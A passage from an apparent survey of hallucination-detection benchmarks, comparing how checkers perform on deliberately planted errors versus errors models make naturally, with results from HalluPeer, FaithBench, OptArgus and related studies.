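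A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose an edit changes the location of Marta Ruiz's warehouse from Lisbon to Porto, but the model flags the date of the sale as the error. The model gets full credit for detecting an error but no credit for locating it.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to maths problems and had a language model replace one step in each with an illogical one. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025, reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so some of their correct reports were probably false alarms that happened to fall on a faulty solution. When Mittal and Arike pointed to one step and asked whether it followed from the earlier ones, the false alarm rate fell to between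 10% and 30%.

Even people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov used model-written texts in which several annotators had marked the hallucinations. They treated one annotator's marks as a prediction and the majority of the others as the right answer. The average F1 was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters. A checker with a span score of 0.6 may therefore do about as well as a person, depending on the measure. Belikova and Rykov also propose a more lenient measure that accepts any mark inside the annotated stretch, but they show that a model could get a perfect score on it by marking a single character of each error.

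Knowing where an error was planted removes only some of this uncertainty. If an edit swaps the seller and the buyer in the warehouse sentence, both names and the verb still appear in the source, so a checker could reasonably mark either name, both names or the whole sentence.

### Altered plans and tool calls

For HaluAgent, the language models changed one turn in a real agent's record and rewrote the later turns to fit. The change affected the agent's plan, its use of a tool or its reading of a tool's output.

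| Altered turn | Recall | Right turn identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Tool call | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| Reading of a tool's output | 83.9% | 51.6% |

A misread output is the most similar of the three to an unfaithful summary. In one record, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports 8, so a checker only has to compare two numbers. A checker often has nothing similar to compare a plan with. In the published example, an agent looking for an actor's films decides to start with Australian productions because the actor is Australian. Nothing in the record supports that priority, but many readers would find it sensible.

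When people checked samples of HaluAgent, they accepted 92% of the individual edits in English and 84% in Chinese, a lower share than for the text passages. Doubtful labels may therefore explain some of the missed plans.

The last column probably counts a missed record as a failure, because the same models averaged about 63% when *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* counted only the records they had flagged. Dividing the last column by recall gives about 62% for all three types. If so, altered plans are harder to detect, but once a model has flagged one, it locates the error about as often as for the other types.

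False alarms are a bigger problem in these records than in the text passages. Accuracy averaged about 59% across both languages, on equal numbers of altered and clean records. Since recall was near 80%, the models must have flagged about 60% of the clean records. In Chinese, two models scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by flagging every record.

The order of difficulty may not hold for other agent records. In *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of 693 annotated records, the best model identified the responsible step 41.1% of the time overall, but only 11.6% for errors in tool use.

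### Edited paragraphs from research papers

Hossain and colleagues took paragraphs from 2,377 papers published between 2018 and 2021, before researchers widely used language models to write. They assigned each paragraph to one of four groups. GPT-4o-mini changed individual words in the first group, replaced whole sentences in the second and altered the theme of the paragraph in the third. The fourth group was a control, in which it made small edits that kept the meaning.

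The model also wrote an explanation of what it had changed in each edit and why the result was or wasn't a hallucination. A smaller model, DeepSeek-7B, checked both the edits and the explanations. Three experts then reviewed 3,407 doubtful cases and rejected 129. They also reviewed 1,000 confident judgments by the smaller model and agreed with 96.6% of them. The final dataset has 62,596 paragraphs.

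Six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters classified each paragraph as containing a hallucination or not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

| Model | Hallucinated paragraphs caught | Clean paragraphs accepted | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88% | 52% | 78% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 97% | 53% | 67% |
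| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 70% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 75% | 43% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B | 94% | 7% | 70% | 51% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |

About 73% of the paragraphs contain a hallucination, so a model that answers "yes" too often can still have high overall accuracy. DeepSeek-Qwen scored far higher than Mistral on that measure, but it flagged nearly every paragraph. Only Phi-4 and Qwen3 scored higher than a model that always answers "yes" would.

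A model without the original paragraph may have no way to detect a changed number. Other errors may be too easy to detect because of how the test paragraphs were selected. GPT-4o-mini wrote five versions of each paragraph, and a formula determined which to keep. It favoured hallucinated versions that were fluent but unlike both the original and the paper's abstract, and clean versions that were close to both. The models under test had access to the abstract, so they could do fairly well by detecting that a paragraph had drifted off topic.

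In a second test, the models had to name the kind of edit. Qwen3 did best, with 42.7% correct, but no model labelled more than 2.4% of the word-level edits correctly. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of such edits, although DeepSeek-Qwen had flagged 95% of them in the first test and Qwen3 had flagged 90%. Overlap between the labels is a more likely cause, because a wrong word usually makes its sentence inaccurate, and the definition of a sentence-level hallucination covers any inaccurate sentence.

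These scores say little about the leading models of 2026, since the largest model in the test has 14 billion parameters.

### Errors inserted into peer reviews

*HalluPeer* contains 38,063 reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The team wrote 205 specific instructions for errors, such as changing the year of a citation, and grouped them into nine broad types. The language model Qwen3-32B then rewrote sentences in the reviews, following only instructions that suited the sentence. For instance, a changed number would usually go into a sentence about experiments.

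The team used only reviews that agreed with the overall summary written for the same paper, to reduce the risk that a review was already wrong. They also used Qwen3-32B to discard rewrites that meant the same as the original sentence. This check didn't use the paper, so a rewrite that the paper supports could still pass.

The team tested older verification tools, prompted language models, and models trained on errors from HalluPeer. The table gives F1 scores for detection, which is the main task, and for marking the wrong words in a review.

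| Checker | Whole reviews | Single sentences | Marking the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, a small trained checker | 0.53 | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.2's F1 score of 0.68 on whole reviews is barely above chance for a checker that flags everything: half of the reviews contain an error, so flagging every review would score 0.67. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 73% of the clean ones. A review has many sentences, and one mistaken objection is enough to get the whole review flagged.

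The best checker and the model that inserted its training errors were both Qwen3-32B, so the checker might have learned to recognise its own style. To test this, the team had Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B insert errors with the same instructions. On the NeurIPS reviews, the checker's F1 for whole reviews was 0.898 on Qwen's errors, 0.878 on Mistral's and 0.917 on Llama's. Its F1 for single sentences shifted by 0.01 to 0.02. Its score for naming the type of error in a sentence fell more, by up to six points.

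The stable scores don't show that the checker uses the paper. The team cut each training input to 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than most conference papers, so the inputs can rarely have included a whole paper. Testing the checker on the reviews alone would show how much it relies on the paper.

None of the nine types isolates changed verbs. The closest to a relation error is "false concatenation", which wrongly combines facts about several things. When GPT-5.2 had to name the type of error in a sentence, its F1 was 0.66 for numbers, 0.34 for entities and 0.12 for false concatenation. The trained Qwen3-32B scored 0.91, 0.83 and 0.82. These scores measure how well a model classifies errors, and a model can detect an error without classifying it correctly. Wrong verbs also appear under other types. For example, one real reviewer wrote that a method has to "minimize" a value that the paper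 maximises, and the team classed this as a reasoning error. HaluReal has no verb edits and SciHallu has no separate count of them, so these benchmarks can't show whether current models still miss more changed verbs than changed names.

### When errors are rare

Two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any checker's output, and found 20 with a hallucination. *HalluPeer* then tested several checkers on the same reviews. The counts are per review, according to the paper's appendix.

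| Checker | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HalluPeer | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Because almost all the reviews were clean, the trained Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate of 22.1% meant that only 20 of its 272 flags were right.

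The same arithmetic applies to any checker. If p is the share of reviews with an error, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

On the planted errors in NeurIPS reviews, this checker had a recall of 85% and a precision of 87%. Half of those reviews contained an error, so its false-positive rate was about 13%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but errors in only 1.7% of reviews, precision would be about 10%. So precision fell from 87% to 7% mostly because real errors are rare. To reach 50% precision on these reviews with full recall, a checker could wrongly flag at most 20 of the 1,141 clean ones, or 1.8%.

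Claude Opus 4.7 meets that standard easily. It missed three of the 20 errors, but this is weak evidence of lower recall than the trained checker's, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 62% to 97% for Claude and 83% to 100% for the trained checker). The difference in false alarms is much too large to be due to chance.

HalluPeer suggests using its checker as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That would cut the number of reviews they need to examine from 1,161 to 272. Such a filter makes sense if missing an error would have serious consequences, or if running the stronger model on every review is too expensive.

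Some false alarms arose because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. Others might be real errors that the experts overlooked, but the team found little evidence of this in a separate test. They ran a trained checker on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 of the cases it flagged. Only 11 (5.5%) were real errors, close to the 7% in the first test.

The real errors also seem to have been easier to notice than the planted ones. The prompted Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the reviews with planted errors and 19 of the 20 with real ones. The experts found those 20 by reading, so the set may leave out errors that are hard for both people and models to see.

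Systems that write better may leave more errors of that kind. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two language models judged sentences that other systems had written from database entries. People found 14 unfaithful outputs from T5-Large, an older system, and each judge flagged 11 of them. People found nine unfaithful outputs from the much newer Nemotron-3-Ultra, of which one judge flagged one and the other flagged none. Seven of the eight Nemotron-3-Ultra outputs that the judges flagged were faithful.

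## Whether results on planted errors carry over to the errors models make

A checker can recognise planted errors almost perfectly and still do little better than guessing on summaries written by models. The most direct evidence comes from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), in which Goyal and Durrett trained checkers on two kinds of planted error and on human labels, and tested them on machine-written summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail and BBC collections.

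One training set uses FactCC's edits, which change, for example, a gold pendant found in a Norfolk field to one found in Ohio. Another takes errors from a model's less likely outputs. The model paraphrases a reference summary in several ways and ranks the results by probability. Goyal and Durrett keep the tenth, assuming that a paraphrase ranked so low often contains a mistake, and label any information it adds as wrong. In one case, the pendant became a necklace. The human-labelled set contains 2,000 BBC summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported words.

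Each set was used to train three checkers, all starting from the same small language model. One judges the whole summary at once. DAE, the link-by-link checker from AdvFact, here rejects a summary if any link is wrong instead of taking an average. DAE-Weak works like DAE but learns only from labels for whole summaries.

The table shows accuracy for the checkers trained on planted errors. The figures for real summaries are balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

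| Training errors | Checker | Planted, CNN/Daily Mail | Real, CNN/Daily Mail | Planted, BBC | Real, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| FactCC's edits | DAE | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| FactCC's edits | DAE-Weak | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| Unlikely paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| Unlikely paraphrases | DAE | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
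| Unlikely paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

The checkers also rank in the wrong order on planted errors made with FactCC's edits. The whole-summary checker is the best of the three on planted errors in both collections and the worst on real ones, although the differences on BBC summaries are too small to mean much.

Accuracy on new planted errors was also a poor guide during training, since it rose steadily while accuracy on human-labelled summaries jumped up and down. For the CNN/Daily Mail results, Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to choose which version of each checker to keep, so even those scores depended partly on human labels.

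### Why the two news collections differ

Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors in 100 BBC summaries written by BART and in 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from ten systems. On a shared sample, they agreed only 74% of the time about which words were wrong, so the share of errors in each category is approximate.

In the BBC summaries, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. In the CNN/Daily Mail collection, only 14% of summaries contained an error, usually an intrinsic one about an event. According to one summary, two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. The summariser had compressed the text and attached the place to the wrong event. FactCC's edits produce event errors almost only by swapping pronouns, but the errors they produce are at least intrinsic, like these.

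The lack of extrinsic errors in FactCC's edits can't fully explain the failure on BBC summaries, because checkers trained on the unlikely paraphrases, which do add new information, failed too.

The labels on the faithful examples may be another cause. Both methods start from reference summaries and treat their content as supported, although most BBC references aren't fully faithful. A checker trained this way learns to accept the kind of addition that human annotators labelled as an error in the test set. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these training labels from the effect of the choice of planted errors.

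Human labels worked much better on BBC summaries. After training on the 2,000 labelled examples, the whole-summary checker reached 65.6%, DAE-Weak 70.9% and DAE 78.7%. DAE was the only one of the three that learned from the marked words, so knowing where an error is seems to help a lot. DAE still scored between 74% and 85% when Goyal and Durrett left the system under test out of its training examples, so training on the same systems as the test gave it little advantage.

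The human labels of real errors didn't carry over to the other collection, though. The best checker trained on them scored 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, about 21 points below the best one trained on FactCC's edits, which planted errors resembling the real ones in those summaries.

### A true summary against a false one

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of unfaithful references by correcting them. About 90% of the true BBC summaries in their benchmark are edited references. The benchmark pairs each true summary with a false summary of the same article, and a language model passes if it scores the true one higher. They tested 23 models of the time, with 1 to 176 billion parameters.

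Some of the false summaries are references altered with FactCC's edits. Others are natural errors by seven summarisation systems. Tam and colleagues scored the summaries in several ways, two of which give very different pictures. One is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the article, as in BARTScore. The other, their default, subtracts what the log-probability would be without the article:

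score = (1/T) · Σₜ [log p(sₜ | d, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) − log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁)]

Here d is the article and s₁ to s_T are the tokens of the summary. A phrase that is likely in any news report adds to this score only if the article makes it even more likely. The table shows how often models scored the true BBC summary higher.

| Model | FactCC's edits, log-probability | Natural errors, log-probability | FactCC's edits, default score | Natural errors, default score |
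|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 97.8% | 32.1% | 75.1% | 72.4% |
| OPT 175B | 97.9% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 98.1% | 32.1% | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| T0 | 96.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% | 46.6% |
| Range for all 23 | 93–98% | 24–34% | 64–90% | 47–75% |

With log-probability, every model scores at least 93% on the edits and at most 34% on natural errors. Much of this gap arises because log-probability mostly favored machine-written text, whether or not it was faithful. Even when the alternative was a faithful machine-written summary, the models scored the corrected reference higher only 16% to 24% of the time.

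The edited summaries score lower than the true ones for a different reason, which is that many of them read badly. Using log-probability, BLOOM scored the true summary higher than every version with a swapped pronoun, but under the default score it did so for only 66.5% of them. For swapped entities, its accuracy was 95.3% with log-probability and 72.1% with the default score.

The default score removes most of the gap for BLOOM and OPT but not for T0, which is the best of the 23 models on FactCC's edits and the worst on natural errors. The two sets of default scores have a rank correlation of about −0.3 over all the models, but about 0.6 over the 17 from the GPT, OPT and BLOOM families. The edits therefore ranked similar models roughly correctly but were misleading for comparing different kinds of model. T0 and FLAN-T5 had been trained on the BBC collection, and Tam and colleagues suggest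 that its unfaithful references taught them to favour unsupported additions, a weakness that didn't show up on FactCC's edits.

The natural errors in this comparison come from separate summarisers, not from the 23 models. Tam and colleagues also had each summariser score its own false summaries and those of the others, and each tended to do worst on its own. A model that writes an error has assigned it a fairly high probability, so there is reason to be wary of using a model's probabilities to check its own output.

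The false summaries for CNN/Daily Mail consist of sentences copied from the article. Copied sentences can still mislead, as when "we" refers to a utility company in the article but seems to mean its regulator in the summary. BLOOM preferred the true summary less than 10% of the time, but it also preferred faithful copied summaries to the references, so it was choosing copied text whether or not it was faithful. It scored 79% on FactCC's edits of the same collection, and that score does not reveal the bias.

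### Optimisation models, data pipelines and translation

Outside summarisation, systems have sometimes ranked in the same order on planted and natural errors, though the evidence is thin. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on optimisation models, the formulas and code that describe a decision problem such as a delivery schedule. Language models write these from a plain-language description, which serves as the source. If the description demands exactly two of something and the formula allows at most two, the formula is unfaithful, even if the computed answer is correct.

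The benchmark has 484 correct optimisation models, 1,266 versions with one planted error each, and 6,292 that 13 language models wrote for the same problems. Experts labelled the last group. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus, which divides the checking among specialised agents, with a single prompt that does all the checking. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test set | Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
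|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reports no error | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors | First error reported is in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors | First error reported is of the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural output | F1 for detecting any error | 52.1% | 61.7% |
| Natural output | Average F1 over four broad categories | 38.2% | 51.2% |

The sets use different measures, so the fall from 72.3% to 52.1% doesn't show how much performance drops on natural errors. Every item in the planted set contains an error, so the single prompt isn't penalized there for reporting errors too often. It reported errors in more than half of the correct models, and such false alarms lower its F1 on natural output. Testing on correct models as well as planted errors can reveal this problem beforehand.

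OptArgus leads on all three sets, but two equally good systems would often finish in the same order on all three by chance. *DataTrace* (2026) tested three systems on finding the root cause of faults in data pipelines. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini ranked the true cause first in 43%, 19% and 11% of runs with planted faults, and in 70%, 45% and 10% of runs on real incidents. The order is the same even though the two sets share no family of fault. But two unrelated rankings of three systems agree one time in six, and there were only ten real incidents. The scores clearly didn't carry over, since GPT-5 did far better on the real faults.

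Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's study of Sinhala-to-English translation has no labelled natural errors, so it leaves unknown how well their detector would find the errors that translation models make. On planted errors, the detector marks hallucinated words with an F1 of 0.84. It does best on antonyms (0.93), changed numbers (0.93) and swapped entities (0.92), and worst on swapped subjects and objects (0.80), where every word has a counterpart in the source.

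They also checked whether the detector uses the source. When they replaced the source with a different Sinhala sentence, the trained detector's F1 fell to 0.31. It flagged 4.5% of faithful translations when given the right source and all of them when given the wrong one. So it does compare the two texts, even though the planted errors contain clues that a detector could use without the source.

This doesn't show that the detector catches the errors translation systems make. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on 1,485 sentences translated by eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. Nobody labelled those translations, so the flags could be mostly real errors or mostly false alarms. Spoken Sinhala often omits the subject, which English translations have to supply. The detector may treat the added subject as invented, which is a likely source of false alarms.

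They cite a 2023 study in which Guerreiro, Voita and Martins objected that synthetic translation errors differ in kind from natural ones. Natural hallucinations in translation include repetitive output and output that is partly or wholly unrelated to the source. Most of the planted errors here change a detail in an otherwise sound translation. The exceptions come from a model that rewrites an English sentence without seeing the Sinhala, so they can't reproduce mistakes caused by misreading the Sinhala.

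The difference affects which methods look useful. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a translation system's own confidence often detects natural hallucinations about as well as more complex metrics that need a reference translation. On the planted errors, confidence added nothing to the trained detector, and the best combination of signals gave it no weight. But a program had made those errors, so Obeysekara and Jayatilleke couldn't record a system's confidence as it made them and had to use the probability a translation model assigned to the edited sentence afterward. Planted errors are therefore a poor test for any method that relies on the model's state while it writes.

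### Summaries on which checkers disagree

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) used only errors that models made themselves. They took summaries by ten language models, ran five popular checkers on them, and selected the source passages whose summaries the checkers disagreed on most often. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled 750 summaries of 75 passages.

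The annotators could call an unsupported phrase unwanted, questionable or benign. A benign hallucination is one that readers would accept because common knowledge or reasoning supports it. For the test, a summary counts as hallucinated if it contains anything unwanted or questionable. Even among specialists, agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose to 0.75 on the clearest categories only after they had discussed their differences.

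A RAGAS metric that uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim had the best balanced accuracy, 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when asked for a single verdict. The versions of AlignScore and MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%. Most checkers failed mainly by accepting summaries with unwanted hallucinations.

These figures would underestimate accuracy in ordinary use. When two checkers disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on disputed summaries must average 50%, however reliable they are elsewhere. The same effect lowers the scores of the five checkers that helped to choose the FaithBench passages. It can't fully explain the low scores, because AlignScore and MiniCheck took no part in the selection and did just as badly, though they may share the weaknesses of the checkers that did.

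Choosing disputed cases also excludes obvious hallucinations and hallucinations that all five checkers miss, which may be the most dangerous. Some of the passages were also unusual because earlier researchers had written them to trick language models, for instance by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for such challenging cases.

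Later work has improved on the low FaithBench scores. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84% for FaithJudge, a judge that runs on o3-mini at a high-effort setting. The same model had scored 59% with Bao and colleagues' plain prompt. The 2025 paper also found some wrong labels in FaithBench, which may explain part of the gap between 84% and a perfect score.

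### A score for a checker and a benchmark together

FaithBench and FactCC's test sentences both contain natural errors, yet a checker can do well on one and fail on the other. Belikova and Rykov propose to treat this as normal. In *Mycelium*, they define a score as a property of a detector d and a benchmark B together:

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

The average runs over the benchmark's examples, ℓ is the benchmark's label, ℓ̂ is the detector's output converted to the same form, and μ is the measure that compares them. Changing the examples, labelling rules, conversion or measure can change the score even when the detector stays the same. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

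Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of their errors:

- **Natural:** models produce the errors while doing the intended task, and people or programs label them afterwards.
- **Semi-natural:** models produce the errors under conditions that make them likelier, such as the missing context in PsiloQA.
- **Synthetic:** a person, program or model creates the errors on purpose.

The categories are useful, but a dataset's name doesn't always show which one fits. Belikova and Rykov class FAVA's benchmark as synthetic, although its test passages contain natural errors. FaithBench is closer to semi-natural than it looks, because it includes trick passages and selects disputed cases.

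The framework also helps to separate two reasons why a planted score might mislead. If wₜ is the share of errors of type t and rₜ is the share of that type a checker catches, its overall recall is

R = Σₜ wₜ · rₜ

Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong names and 30% of wrong verbs. On a planted set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 60%. Its expected recall is 78% for a summariser whose errors are 80% names and 20% verbs, and 42% if those shares are reversed. A researcher who knows what share of a summariser's errors are of each type can reweight the planted results in this way without planting new errors.

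The correction assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to detect. Das and colleagues' comparison of similar and dissimilar names gives reason to doubt this. A label such as "entity error" covers both absurd and subtle replacements.

### The dispute over realism

Results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones because the mixture of errors is wrong and because planting leaves traces. For the HaluEval benchmark, ChatGPT wrote wrong answers to questions on request. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that these averaged 66 characters, while the benchmark's ordinary answers averaged 14. A checker could tell most of them apart by length without learning anything about natural hallucinations.

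*PARALLAX* (2026) tested six benchmarks for such traces, using a baseline that relies only on the text of the answers. On the four benchmarks that supply ready-made correct and hallucinated answers, including HaluEval, the baseline's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.98. On the two in which a model had answered freely, it was about 0.50, the level of guessing. The baseline's results also explained 81% of the variation in other methods' scores on the ready-made answers, but only 8% on the free ones. The benchmarks with ready-made answers had apparently measured largely how easily the answers could be told apart by surface features.

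Surface clues can also appear in errors that weren't planted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in models' ordinary output too, and that length alone often detected them as well as more elaborate methods. A benchmark with no length difference could therefore be less realistic than one with a modest difference. HaluEval's length gap is a problem because it is large and because it came from asking a model to hallucinate.

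Even very plausible planted errors may not answer either objection. In *CORRECT* (2025), people who tried to tell planted errors in the records of AI agents from real ones judged 47.1% of the planted records to be genuine, and only 42.3% of the genuine ones. But a trained checker may notice patterns that people miss, and a set of individually convincing errors can still contain the wrong proportions of each type. BUMP's human-written errors, for example, are also hard to detect but don't have the same mix of types as a summariser's.

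Training on planted errors may fail even when they closely match the errors models make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted mistakes in worked multiplications that covered nearly all the exact errors the models made themselves, but training on them didn't lead the models to correct their own work. Correcting one's own mistakes is a different task from judging a claim against a source, but the result shows that training on the right errors doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended skill. Transfer does sometimes happen. *HalluPeer*'s trained checker caught the errors in real reviews, though with many false alarms, and in image restoration a detector from *HalluGen* (2025) had an AUC of 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of planted error and 0.73 on real output.

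The best argument for planting errors is that researchers know what caused a score to change. Tam and colleagues' natural pairs differed in authorship and style as well as in truth, and when the summaries were scored by log-probability, the models chose by style. A minimal pair with a well-written error rules out style as an explanation. The results on *GO FIGURE*'s human-labelled summaries were also hard to interpret because those summaries differed in much besides their errors.

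Planting also supplies errors that are too rare to collect. Of the 6,292 optimisation models in OptArgus's natural set, 92 had an error in the objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise. Experts had to label about 68 models to find each one. Such an error can make a system pursue the opposite of what its user wanted, so a test shouldn't depend on how often these errors turn up naturally.

Planted errors are easy to renew. Human labels describe the systems that wrote the labelled text, so they become less relevant as those systems fall out of use. A program can plant errors in next year's summaries, which also gives checkers text they can't have seen in training. But if it still uses rules from 2019, it will plant the same kinds of errors in the new text. Zhang and colleagues had to classify natural errors to learn that new entities had become a rare mistake in GPT-4's replies.
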